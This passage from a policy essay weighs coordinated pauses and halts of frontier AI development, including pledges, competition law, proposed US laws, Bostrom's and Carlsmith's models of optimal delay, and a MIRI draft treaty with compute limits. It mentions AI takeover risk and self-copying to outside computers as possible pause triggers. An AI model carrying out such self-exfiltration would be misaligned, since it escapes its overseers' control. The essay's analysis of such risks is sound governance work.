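Such promises would mean more if the companies said exactly what would trigger them. Others can check a trigger such as "when an outside evaluator finds that a model can copy itself to another company's computers", but "when AI becomes too dangerous" leaves each company to decide for itself. Anthropic's trouble with biology shows how hard it is to choose a good test. The test has to give a result within weeks, before the next model makes that result out of date. The companies also have to agree beforehand what to do about an unclear result. They will sometimes stop unnecessarily if they treat it as a failure, as Anthropic did with biological risks, but they may never stop if they treat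 it as a pass.

Who runs the test also matters, because a developer that must stop when it finds a danger has a reason not to look very hard. Anthropic has begun working with the embedded outside evaluators it promised in September, including METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. If its rivals did the same, each company would have some independent evidence about the others.

The companies could also sign a pledge that takes effect once enough of them have joined. Several American states have used this method in an agreement to give their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote. The agreement binds them only once they together hold a majority of the electoral votes, so a state can join early without putting itself at a disadvantage.

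In the earlier example of five companies, three would stop if the others did, and the two determined to continue are a year behind. If each of the three promises to stop only when all four others do, none of them will stop. If they sign a pledge that takes effect with three signatures, they can gain about a year. The number of signatures required has to suit the situation, because requiring all five would give each determined company a veto, and requiring only two would leave the third free to race ahead.

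Anthropic's 2026 policy contains a limited version of this idea. The company made extra commitments that apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following its industry-wide recommendations. But Anthropic made these commitments alone, and each rival would have to make its own matching promise.

### Coordinated pausing

Two AI governance researchers, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposed a more detailed arrangement in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It has five steps:

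1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work as well.
4. The developers study the dangerous capability and put safety precautions in place.
5. They resume the paused work only after reaching agreed safety thresholds.

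The third step changes the incentives most. Normally, a company that finds a danger in its own model and stops falls behind its rivals. If they have to stop too, it can disclose the danger without losing its position. Amodei made a similar point in September 2026 when he wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the break-in at Hugging Face had happened to it. Under coordinated pausing, a failure like OpenAI's could have stopped related work at the other companies as well.

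A company that is behind loses less by pausing, so it may want a very broad definition of "related work", while the leader will want a narrow one. A developer that never joined the scheme can use the pause to catch up.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a scheme for getting AI developers to pause. In the loosest, only public pressure makes developers pause. In the second, the developers agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions. In the third, a single auditor tests models from several developers, who have agreed to pause if any model fails. In the strictest, the law requires both the tests and the pauses.

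Agreements between developers may be illegal, and Alaga and Schuett regard competition law as one of the main obstacles. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement between rivals to delay their products can look like a cartel limiting supply. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to accept that competition itself could be the danger and held that such an argument should be made to Congress.

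Developers that agreed to pause would have to make almost the same argument. An agreement on how to test models would probably be easier to defend than one on when to release them, because the companies could still compete. Amodei thinks the companies will need the government's help with this kind of legal difficulty.

This matters for a complaint that David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, made soon after Amodei's September essay. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) summarizes the complaint in its headline, which says that AI companies do not need Washington's permission to slow down. That is true of any one company, as Anthropic's delay shows, but it is much less clear that several companies can agree to slow down together without permission. They are, however, free to jointly ask Congress for a law that slows them all.

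### One law for every company

Governments often deal with harmful competition between companies by imposing the same rule on all of them. A company that would lose customers by waiting 90 days on its own loses far fewer if all its domestic rivals must wait too. Because the law binds every company, including any that would never have signed a pledge, the companies do not need to trust one another or make an agreement that a court might strike down.

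That last point is central to Amodei's case for legislation. He thinks nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves completely, because a single company that defected could put the public at risk. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts the industry because Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. But that is a reason to let governments write and enforce the rules, which Amodei also wants.

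The voluntary approach has not replaced a law so far. On 29 September 2026 the main developers signed an accord at the White House, promising to police themselves. Two months later, VandeHei and Allen (2026) observed in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

In November Amodei proposed a federal law with five parts, described in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outside testers would examine the models, and the government could block commercial releases and training runs that posed an unacceptable risk. Every frontier developer would have to accept embedded evaluators. The fourth part is the waiting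 period before a much more capable model can help improve its successors.

The fifth part would control how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Amodei suggests the government could either limit the compute companies use for AI research or block new models whose safeguards had not kept up with their abilities. He prefers the second option because a company could then move faster by making its models safer. A limit on compute would be easier to measure, but it would slow careful and careless companies alike. The second option requires somebody to judge whether a model is safe enough, and Anthropic's experience suggests the answer will often be unclear.

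Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum, leaving states free to go further in most areas. Companies would also remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness, even if they obeyed the new law. Zvi strongly agrees on both points.

These measures would slow development and create the power to stop particular models. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further. According to the magazine Reason, it would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason objected that the definitions would criminalize some existing AI. Any ban that tries to stop developers before they reach superintelligence faces this difficulty, because the precursors of a dangerous system may also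 be useful products. Casar has since named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress.

OpenAI has suggested yet another approach, a series of shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability.

None of these proposals is law. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and their leaders say they will make AI regulation a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may be willing to work with the Democrats.

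### Who gains from the rules

Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He argues that big developers can afford the fixed costs of assessments and audits, but that the plan would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses now use.

Fixed compliance costs do weigh more heavily on smaller companies. A cost of $20 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 40% for one that earns $50 million. But Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most makers of small models would not pay. The cost would fall on a newcomer trying to reach the frontier, which could protect Anthropic and OpenAI from future competitors. That may be an advantage to somebody who thinks an extra frontier developer adds to the danger, but it is a serious drawback to somebody who worries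 more about a few companies holding too much power.

The exemption for small models also creates a problem. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller systems that anyone can download and alter, which leaves few safeguards in place. As algorithms improve, models below the frontier will be able to do things that only the best models can do today, so Congress would have to revise the boundary or accept more risk.

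### The limits of a national lead

Trump has rejected calls for a pause because he thinks it would give China an edge. Amodei answers that the United States can regulate its own companies and hold China back at the same time. He would block exports of chips and chip-making equipment, stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad, protect models from theft, and crack down on distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another.

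A slowdown imposed by national law reduces a country's lead, much as a company's delay reduces its own. Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. Suppose it is nine months, and that Chinese developers keep moving at the speed American ones had before the law. If the law makes American progress a quarter slower, the lead will last three years. If it halves the speed, the lead will last 18 months. If export controls slow China by as much as the law slows the United States, the lead will not shrink.

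With the same nine-month lead, a complete halt in the United States alone would let China catch up in nine months. Export controls could delay this, but a halt with no end date would eventually require China to stop as well.

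## Whether a coordinated halt would be worth its costs if it held

Even if China and everyone else able to build superintelligence stopped, and nobody cheated, the halt would have drawbacks, such as delayed medicines and the power it would give whoever enforced it. Whether it was worthwhile would depend mostly on how much safer superintelligence became in the meantime.

### What a halt could achieve

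Safety research takes time, and Carlsmith argues that developers need enough of it at each stage of building AI to make sure the next models will not destroy humanity. If humanity can survive some realistic futures only by slowing down, then people who rule out slowing down are in effect planning to die in those futures. He accepts that in some other futures restraint makes things worse.

A halt would also keep options open, because governments that wait can still build later. Carlsmith especially values having the ability to halt before anyone needs it, since strong evidence of danger may arrive late.

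*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) argues that safety research is falling far behind. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban, quotes Amodei's estimate that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models. The estimate does not show how quickly researchers would learn the rest during a halt. If they made no progress, a temporary halt would only postpone the danger.

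Nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces the risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) infers a rate from estimates by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group puts the risk of catastrophe at 75% if development goes at full speed, and at about 40% if governments cap the risk each company may take. Gan treats the second case as a 12-month pause at the start. For the pause to lower the risk that much, each month of safety research has to remove 8.3% of all later danger, or about 64% over the year. Gan measures danger as a total hazard *H*, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*), so 75% corresponds to a hazard of 1.386. The year's research cuts this to 0.493, and running existing models during the pause adds 0.018. The total of 0.511 gives a probability of 40%.

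Gan started from the 40%, so this shows how productive safety research must be if the forecasters are right, and is not evidence that a year's pause would work so well. The starting risk is also disputed. Gan notes that another group of forecasters gives a 25% chance of an AI takeover by 2100, and that the median answers in surveys of AI researchers are 5–10%.

### The cost of waiting for people now alive

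The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped describe the unilateralist's curse, thinks people underestimate the harm of delay. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure disease and reverse ageing.

He begins with a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Building it now therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the risk that it kills everyone, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be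 33%.

A halt is a delay, however, and a patient can wait for a better surgeon. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is *P* now and would be *P*′ in a year, and that a fraction *m* of people die each year from other causes. Someone alive today has a 1 − *P* chance of a very long life if superintelligence arrives now, and a (1 − *m*)(1 − *P*′) chance if it arrives next year. Waiting gives the better chance when:

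*P* − *P*′ > *m*(1 − *P*′)

The left side is the year's fall in AI risk. The right side is the chance of dying while waiting, multiplied by the chance that superintelligence would have gone well. Bostrom's full model also counts the years people live before superintelligence and the deaths that continue after it. If the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at a continuous rate *r*, and yearly death rates are *m*₀ before superintelligence and *m*₁ after it, the best time to wait is:

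*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting does not pay at all.

Long waits are best when safety research is neither very fast nor very slow. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show this for a starting risk of 50%. If research removes only 1% of the remaining risk each year, people now alive do best to go ahead immediately. If it removes 10%, they should wait 9.4 years, and if it removes 90%, 1.7 years. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the value of one more month's delay likewise rises and then falls as safety research becomes more productive.

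### Two death rates and a worked example

Bostrom puts the yearly death rate at 2.5%, or one in 40, because the average person has 40 years left. Carlsmith divides about 60 million deaths a year by 8 billion people and gets 0.75%. He thinks Bostrom's figure is too high, though he has not fully worked out why the two differ.

Much of the gap arises because most people's risk of death is low now and will rise as they age, whereas Bostrom's constant rate applies the same risk to every year, including the next few. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, which agrees with Carlsmith. The lower rate is therefore better for judging a halt of a few years. It is too low for a halt of several decades, since a constant 0.75% would mean that people had an average of 133 years left.

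To see what difference this makes, suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 30% when a halt begins, and that each year of research removes a fifth of whatever risk remains. A further year is worth waiting for if the fall in risk is larger than the cost of waiting, with both in percentage points:

| Year of the halt | Risk at the end of the year | Fall in risk during the year | Cost of waiting at 2.5% | Cost of waiting at 0.75% |
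|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.0% | 6.0 | 1.9 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 19.2% | 4.8 | 2.0 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 15.4% | 3.8 | 2.1 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 12.3% | 3.1 | 2.2 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 9.8% | 2.5 | 2.3 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 7.9% | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 3.2% | 0.81 | 2.4 | 0.73 |
| 11 | 2.6% | 0.64 | 2.4 | 0.73 |

With Bostrom's death rate, waiting a fifth year is barely worthwhile and waiting a sixth is not. With Carlsmith's, waiting is worthwhile until the end of the tenth year.

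These answers don't show how people's interests conflict. Bostrom points out that people who are old or sick have less time to wait, and that people whose lives are going badly have less to lose. Both groups should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are young, healthy and comfortable. If policy gives extra weight to the worst off, the best halt is shorter.

### If future generations count

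Bostrom deliberately leaves out people who do not exist yet. Carlsmith calls ignoring them "a morally glaring omission" when the whole future of humanity is at stake. Once they count, the main risk of waiting is that another disaster, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war, ends civilization first. Carlsmith puts this risk at roughly 0.1% a year, or about 10% over a century. If superintelligence would remove that danger, the same rule applies with a much smaller *m*, and in the example waiting remains worthwhile for 19 years.

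The speed of safety research matters even more when we compare the three rates. For a starting risk of 30%, the best length of a halt is:

| Share of remaining risk that research removes each year | Bostrom's death rate (2.5%) | Carlsmith's death rate (0.75%) | Risk to civilization (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 years | 5 years | 8 years |
| 20% | 5 years | 10 years | 19 years |
| 5% | No halt | 17 years | 54 years |

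When research is slow, someone using Bostrom's figure would not wait at all, while someone who cared only about the survival of civilization would wait 54 years. The risk would still be about 2% by then, but waiting longer would add more danger than it removed. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) similarly finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity.

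Carlsmith concludes that an ideal halt would probably last at least a few years, and perhaps quite a bit longer. But he criticises campaigners who would halt for any risk, or demand something like a formal proof of safety. If the risk in the example started at 1%, the first year of a halt would lower it by 0.2 percentage points. That reduction would justify the year's halt for the sake of civilization, but not at either death rate.

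The background risk may also change during a halt. Existing AI could make biological weapons easier to build, which would make waiting more dangerous, or narrower AI tools could improve defences and make it less dangerous. Superintelligence might also bring new dangers, which would make getting it sooner less valuable than assumed here.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom also misjudges what living people want. He thinks most people would be appalled at accepting even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000, and that nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom does consider people's reluctance to gamble with their lives, which somewhat lengthens the optimal wait, and he says that his models do not by themselves support any policy. But the models do not address consent, and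 nobody gains permission to risk people's lives by calculating that they would benefit.

### An early halt or a late one

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have a system that is nearly ready, because they can then study that system and use it in their research. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth": move quickly towards superintelligence, then pause for months or a few years before releasing it.

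He also models a pause with safety tests. A system takes a new test each time research cuts its risk by a fifth, and its chance of failing equals its risk of causing catastrophe. The best plan is to go ahead soon if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. The tests can identify very dangerous systems but cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

A late halt leaves little room for error. In Gan's scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. Half of the danger comes from operating the latest model, which a pause in research does not stop. Governments that waited for the most useful moment would need to recognise it within weeks and keep a very dangerous system contained. Researchers would learn less per month during an early halt, but governments could more easily start it in time.

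### Lost cures and lost income

Both death rates depend on the assumption that superintelligence would prevent almost all deaths. If it could prevent only half, waiting would result in about half as many avoidable deaths. Slow clinical trials would make less difference, because starting them a year later would still delay their completion by a year.

A halt need not stop all medical AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which argues for a long moratorium, would let narrow systems for biology and medicine continue and permit more uses as people came to understand AI better. Carlsmith suspects that such tools will deliver less of what people want from superintelligence than their supporters hope. Still, any life-extending treatment the tools produced would reduce what people lose by waiting. In Bostrom's example, if a treatment expected within five years would slow age-related decline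 by 90%, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence.

Gan estimates what customers would lose if a developer spent more of its compute on safety. If the developer did only safety research for 7.5 months and then resumed development at the usual pace, customers would lose about 4% of the value of AI services over five years. In a stricter version, the safety research lasts a year and customers get nothing for 30 months. They lose only 13%, because most of the value comes later, when the models are better. The risk of catastrophe falls to 8%, even if safety research is about 30% less productive than in Gan's main estimate.

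These figures do not include the effects on jobs or investment. Bostrom worries that a halt could cause a recession and leave people pessimistic and more willing to fight over what they have. A halt that applied only to new frontier models would let companies keep selling their existing models, which should make these effects milder.

### Power for whoever polices the halt

Carlsmith's greatest worry about restraint is that it could concentrate power. He is less concerned about national regulators, because they can approve AI without controlling any, just as the American aviation regulator certifies planes without building them. But rival states may not find a neutral body they all trust. They might instead merge their AI projects into one, or one state might use overwhelming military strength to impose the halt on everyone else. Policing research into better algorithms would also take far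 more surveillance than watching large data centres. Bostrom adds that if a halt exempted national security, AI work would move into the military, where the public could see less of it and somebody could use it to stage a coup.

A race can concentrate power too, since the winner might dominate everyone else. A halt would give countries time to strengthen their checks on whoever controls AI. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight of the halt among several independent bodies, making them work in public and setting expiry dates for their powers. He is unsure whether a halt would help or hurt overall, noting that the distribution of power can easily get worse during a pause, while technical knowledge rarely does.

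The same calculation can include this danger. Suppose that policing the halt carries a 0.5% chance each year of a permanent tyranny as bad as extinction. The yearly risk to civilization from waiting then rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, and the best length for a halt in the worked example falls from 19 years to 11. If the chance of tyranny is 2% a year, the best length falls to six years. So even a serious danger of tyranny leaves a case for a halt of several years, but it greatly weakens the case for one lasting decades.

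### Ground lost to authoritarian states

A perfect halt could freeze every country where it stands, but Carlsmith thinks that in practice democracies might lose some or all of their lead, because other countries would have time to catch up or might learn secrets that developers had to share to show their systems were safe. The lead could shrink even if everyone kept the agreement. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a rival would need 12 months to catch up at the start of a pause, but fewer than six after two years, because compute keeps growing.

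How much it matters if a halt erases the democracies' lead depends on how bad a world led by the rival would be. In the earlier two-country example, a world led by your own side is worth 100, one led by the rival 40, and extinction 0. Suppose that without a halt the risk of extinction is 30% and the democracies have an 80% chance of finishing first. Their expected value is 0.7 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40), or 61.6. If a halt lowers the risk to 10% but erases their lead, reducing their chance of finishing first to 50%, the expected value is 0.9 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40), or 63, which is only slightly better than no halt. If they could keep their lead during the halt, the expected value would be about 79.

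Someone who thought the rival's world was no better than extinction would reject the halt that lost them the lead, because it would lower the value from 56 to 45. Carlsmith thinks people who worry about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit trade-offs like this. But racing doesn't guarantee protection against authoritarian rule either, since an authoritarian state might win.

### A jump when the halt ends

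If companies keep buying chips during a halt, they will have much more compute when it ends. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling the compute used for research doubles its speed. After a two-year halt, a developer would have 16 times as much compute and could do research four times as fast. By Gan's formulas, development that would have taken 18 months would then take about six and a half.

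Better algorithms could make the jump larger, but demand for chips might fall during a halt, which would make it smaller. Bostrom worries that such a rapid advance would be riskier than steady progress, and that people would have had no chance to learn from the weaker systems in between.

The danger comes from lifting every limit at once. Gan shows that a developer that stopped for a year could follow its original timetable with an eighth of its compute, instead of the half it would have needed before. It could spend much of the rest on safety, which would make development safer, but only if some rule still controlled the pace. Without one, each developer would have a strong reason to put all its compute into development before its rivals did.

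### A temporary halt that becomes permanent

Bostrom compares people who keep extending a halt to a swimmer who keeps putting off entering cold water. Each time the halt is due to end, they may decide it is too soon. This could happen even if everyone were consistent, because the people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting, and others like them would replace them. Competition would normally end the delay, so Bostrom worries most about an international body with wide discretion over timing. He is more comfortable with a leading developer pausing alone, since that pause ends when somebody catches up.

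A short overrun would do little harm. In the worked example, with Bostrom's death rate, someone now alive has a 70% chance of living to benefit from superintelligence if there is no halt, 79% with a five-year halt, and 78% with a seven-year halt. A 14-year halt lowers the chance to 69%, worse than no halt. With Carlsmith's death rate, a halt would have to last more than 47 years to be worse than none, though a period that long would require a higher death rate than the one he uses.

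If the halt never ended, nobody would get the benefits. A reader commenting on *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a post on LessWrong, points out that a permanent ban could count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died because of it. Carlsmith also thinks it would be a serious mistake never to build superintelligence, but he doubts that anyone could keep up a ban forever and is more worried that a halt will end too soon. An expiry date would guard against a permanent halt but make a premature end more likely.

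### What people would do with the time

Carlsmith would use the time mainly for alignment research. Human researchers are scarce and slow, so they might need a very long halt to solve a hard version of the problem. AI could do the work much faster, but the halt would have to allow enough compute and access to fairly capable models, and those models would have to be safe themselves. Using AI this way could determine whether a halt is worthwhile. If people working alone removed 5% of the remaining risk each year and AI raised that to 20%, the best length for a halt in the example would fall from 17 years to 10 at Carlsmith's death rate. At Bostrom's, it would rise from zero to five years.

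Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people are clever enough to solve alignment at all. They would use a halt to enhance human intelligence, then leave the problem to the enhanced people. Carlsmith expects any biological method to take more than a decade, since researchers would have to develop it and the enhanced people would then have to work on alignment. He also warns that the enhanced people might seek power, much as a misaligned AI might.

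A faster route might be to copy a human brain into a computer, where many copies could run at high speed. Carlsmith thinks this is far off, and cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly. AI could speed up the research, but he expects safe AI researchers to arrive sooner.

The year-by-year rule does not work for plans like these, because the risk might not fall until the enhanced people were ready. We have to judge the halt as a whole. Suppose it takes 15 years and then lowers the risk from 30% to 5%. With Bostrom's death rate, someone now alive would have a 65% chance of living to benefit from superintelligence, compared with 70% if there were no halt. With Carlsmith's, the chance would be 85%. If the risk without a halt were 90%, waiting would be far better even with Bostrom's death rate, raising the chance from 10% to 65%.

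## What an international halt would forbid, and how long its limits would hold

A halt of 10 or 15 years needs rules that still work in its last year. Such rules are hard to write because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute.

In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil called for a global cap on the compute that anyone could use to train an AI system. They expected it to end the race between companies while leaving most other AI work alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a much fuller plan, a draft treaty with fifteen articles. Its four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as does Nate Soares. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join, and no member could develop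 superintelligence or let anyone on its territory do so.

### Limits on training, chips and research

The draft sorts training runs by the total compute they use:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

MIRI's *Summary* of the draft gives a separate limit on post-training, the further training of a model that has already learned to predict text. Without that limit, a developer could spend up to 10^24 FLOP improving a strong existing model.

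These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. By that year, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, beginning with GPT-4. The draft would therefore push new training well below the frontier instead of freezing it there. Scher and colleagues prefer low limits because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and they think too high a limit could do enormous harm.

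A second rule would require anyone with more than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip), or the equivalent, to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But they would pass 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, so someone could break the approval rule with a cluster small enough to escape monitoring.

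The draft would also restrict research, because better methods can make up for a lack of compute. The restrictions would cover research into making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and into more efficient AI chips. They would also cover ways to train one model across many scattered computers, which would make the chip rule easier to evade. An international technical body would decide which research needed review and which was banned. Even approved training runs could use only approved methods, so inspectors who found an unapproved method would have evidence of forbidden research.

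Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. They estimate that the research they want to stop requires skills that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have.

### What would stay legal

People could keep using today's AI models. Developers could train small models without asking anyone and build specialised tools for driving, medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industry. The technical body could also authorise certain specialised training runs, such as those for medicine or safety work.

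This permission assumes that existing models are safe to use. Scher and colleagues wanted governments to act before anyone had trained an AI that could cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research. After that, they write, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training, which would take more invasive measures. If Anthropic is right that it has already reached its own threshold for AI that can do much of the work of AI research, states that adopted the draft now would probably need rules on the use of some existing models, and the draft mostly avoids such rules.

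### A staged start and its costs

MIRI describes a path by which the United States and China would reach this agreement in stages. They begin by promising not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Each government starts tracking the chips and AI research in its own country, and both fund work on verification. Next they set up secure channels between senior officials, tell each other about their most consequential AI systems and give notice of major training runs. After that, they negotiate limits on training, jointly test ways to verify them, and sign a binding agreement that other countries can join.

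A slow start lets two distrustful governments learn whether the other keeps small promises. But chips spread and methods improve in the meantime, and Scher and colleagues warn that both make a later halt harder to verify.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up some useful AI, end the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets through inspections. They also acknowledge that governments could abuse the agreement's powers to monitor training and track researchers, but they think a race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule.

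The proposed agreement would also let chips continue to exist, so a state that openly broke it might be able to build superintelligence quickly, leaving others little time to respond. If the coalition dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. But people would then lose much of the AI they already use, and far fewer governments would probably sign.

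### How better methods wear a limit down

Suppose that the leading developer stops after training a model with an amount of compute *C*. A rival has only a fraction *f* of that amount, or *fC*. If methods improve so that the compute needed for a given capability falls *g*-fold each year, then after *t* years it takes only *C*/*g*^*t* to match the leader's model. The rival can do so when *C*/*g*^*t* = *fC*, which gives:

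*t* = ln(1/*f*) / ln(*g*)

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that compute needs fall threefold a year. This is close to a halving every eight months, which makes *g* about 2.8. A newer estimate, by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, is about sixfold a year. They put many different tests of AI on one scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. The time a rival would need to match a frozen frontier is then:

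| Rival's compute as a share of the leader's | Needs halve every eight months | Needs fall sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 years | 1.3 years |
| 1% | 4.4 years | 2.6 years |
| 0.01% | 8.9 years | 5.1 years |

The formula assumes that the rival starts with methods as good as the leader's and that its compute stays the same. The rival will take longer if it has to rediscover those methods, and less time if its compute grows, because growth in compute multiplies with progress in methods. With sixfold annual progress and compute that doubles every year, it would go from 1% to parity in about 1.9 years instead of 2.6.

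A halt could keep lowering its thresholds to compensate. The draft lets the technical body update them, and its director-general can change key thresholds in an emergency for up to 30 days before the United States and China have to approve. But to give the same protection each year, the 16-chip limit would have to fall as fast as methods improved. It would reach a single H100 in about two and a half years if methods improved threefold a year, or about a year and a half if they improved sixfold. An H100 is only 3 to 10 times as powerful as most consumer hardware, so the rule would soon have to cover home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

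Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut compute needs 7.2-fold by itself, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. Governments can prepare for a steady decline in the compute needed, but a jump could make a threshold ineffective before anyone noticed a problem. A different approach to AI that needed far less compute would be worse, because the agreement relies on advanced AI requiring large clusters of chips.

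### Whether a halt would slow the research

These figures assume that research continues at full speed, which a halt would try to prevent. To keep a rival with 1% of the leader's compute from catching up for 10 years, the compute needed to reach a given capability must fall by no more than about 1.6-fold a year. For 20 years, the limit is about 1.26-fold. The draft proposes a halt that could last decades, so its success depends more on the research restrictions than on the exact number in the training rule.

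The training limit might itself slow research, because some improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical design that would make a run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. Researchers who could not exceed 10^24 FLOP might never discover such a design, and would get less from it if they did. Under a halt, they would also have less money and fewer colleagues. But Davidson was asking whether AI could rapidly improve itself, and concluded that scale dependence was probably not much of an obstacle to that.

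Another way to slow research is to limit the compute it uses. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which a company cuts the share of its compute used to improve capabilities from 66% to 20%, and uses 51% to serve customers. Someone then has to decide what counts as improving capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather include some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI, since companies will relabel whatever they can. They exclude experiments that need little compute because they consider the effect of such experiments negligible. That is reasonable for a slowdown at large companies, but a halt lasting many years would also have to account for clever ideas that can be tested on a few chips.

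AI could instead shorten the time these limits hold. A ban that affects a few thousand researchers does much less if existing models can do the same work in secret. If AI doubled the speed of progress in methods, every time in the table would halve, and a rival with 1% of the leader's compute could catch up in about 1.3 years at the faster rate. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI as already automating more and more of AI development. A halt that begins once this automation is under way has to limit how people use their models, or its other limits may not last long.

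### The compute behind Claude

California and New York already have laws that use a compute threshold, 10^26 FLOP, to decide which models count as frontier models. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less compute than that, and in many cases considerably less. Outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute the company used. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, thinks recent gains have come mostly from better methods.

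Kaplan also thinks that a developer might stay at the frontier in future without using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press account of the essay. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since developers also need it for experiments and for producing training data. A rule that counts only the final training run leaves out much of that compute.

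IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, Kaplan's fellow co-founder, gave the Hugging Face break-in as an example of what a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs by itself had left outside the rules. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

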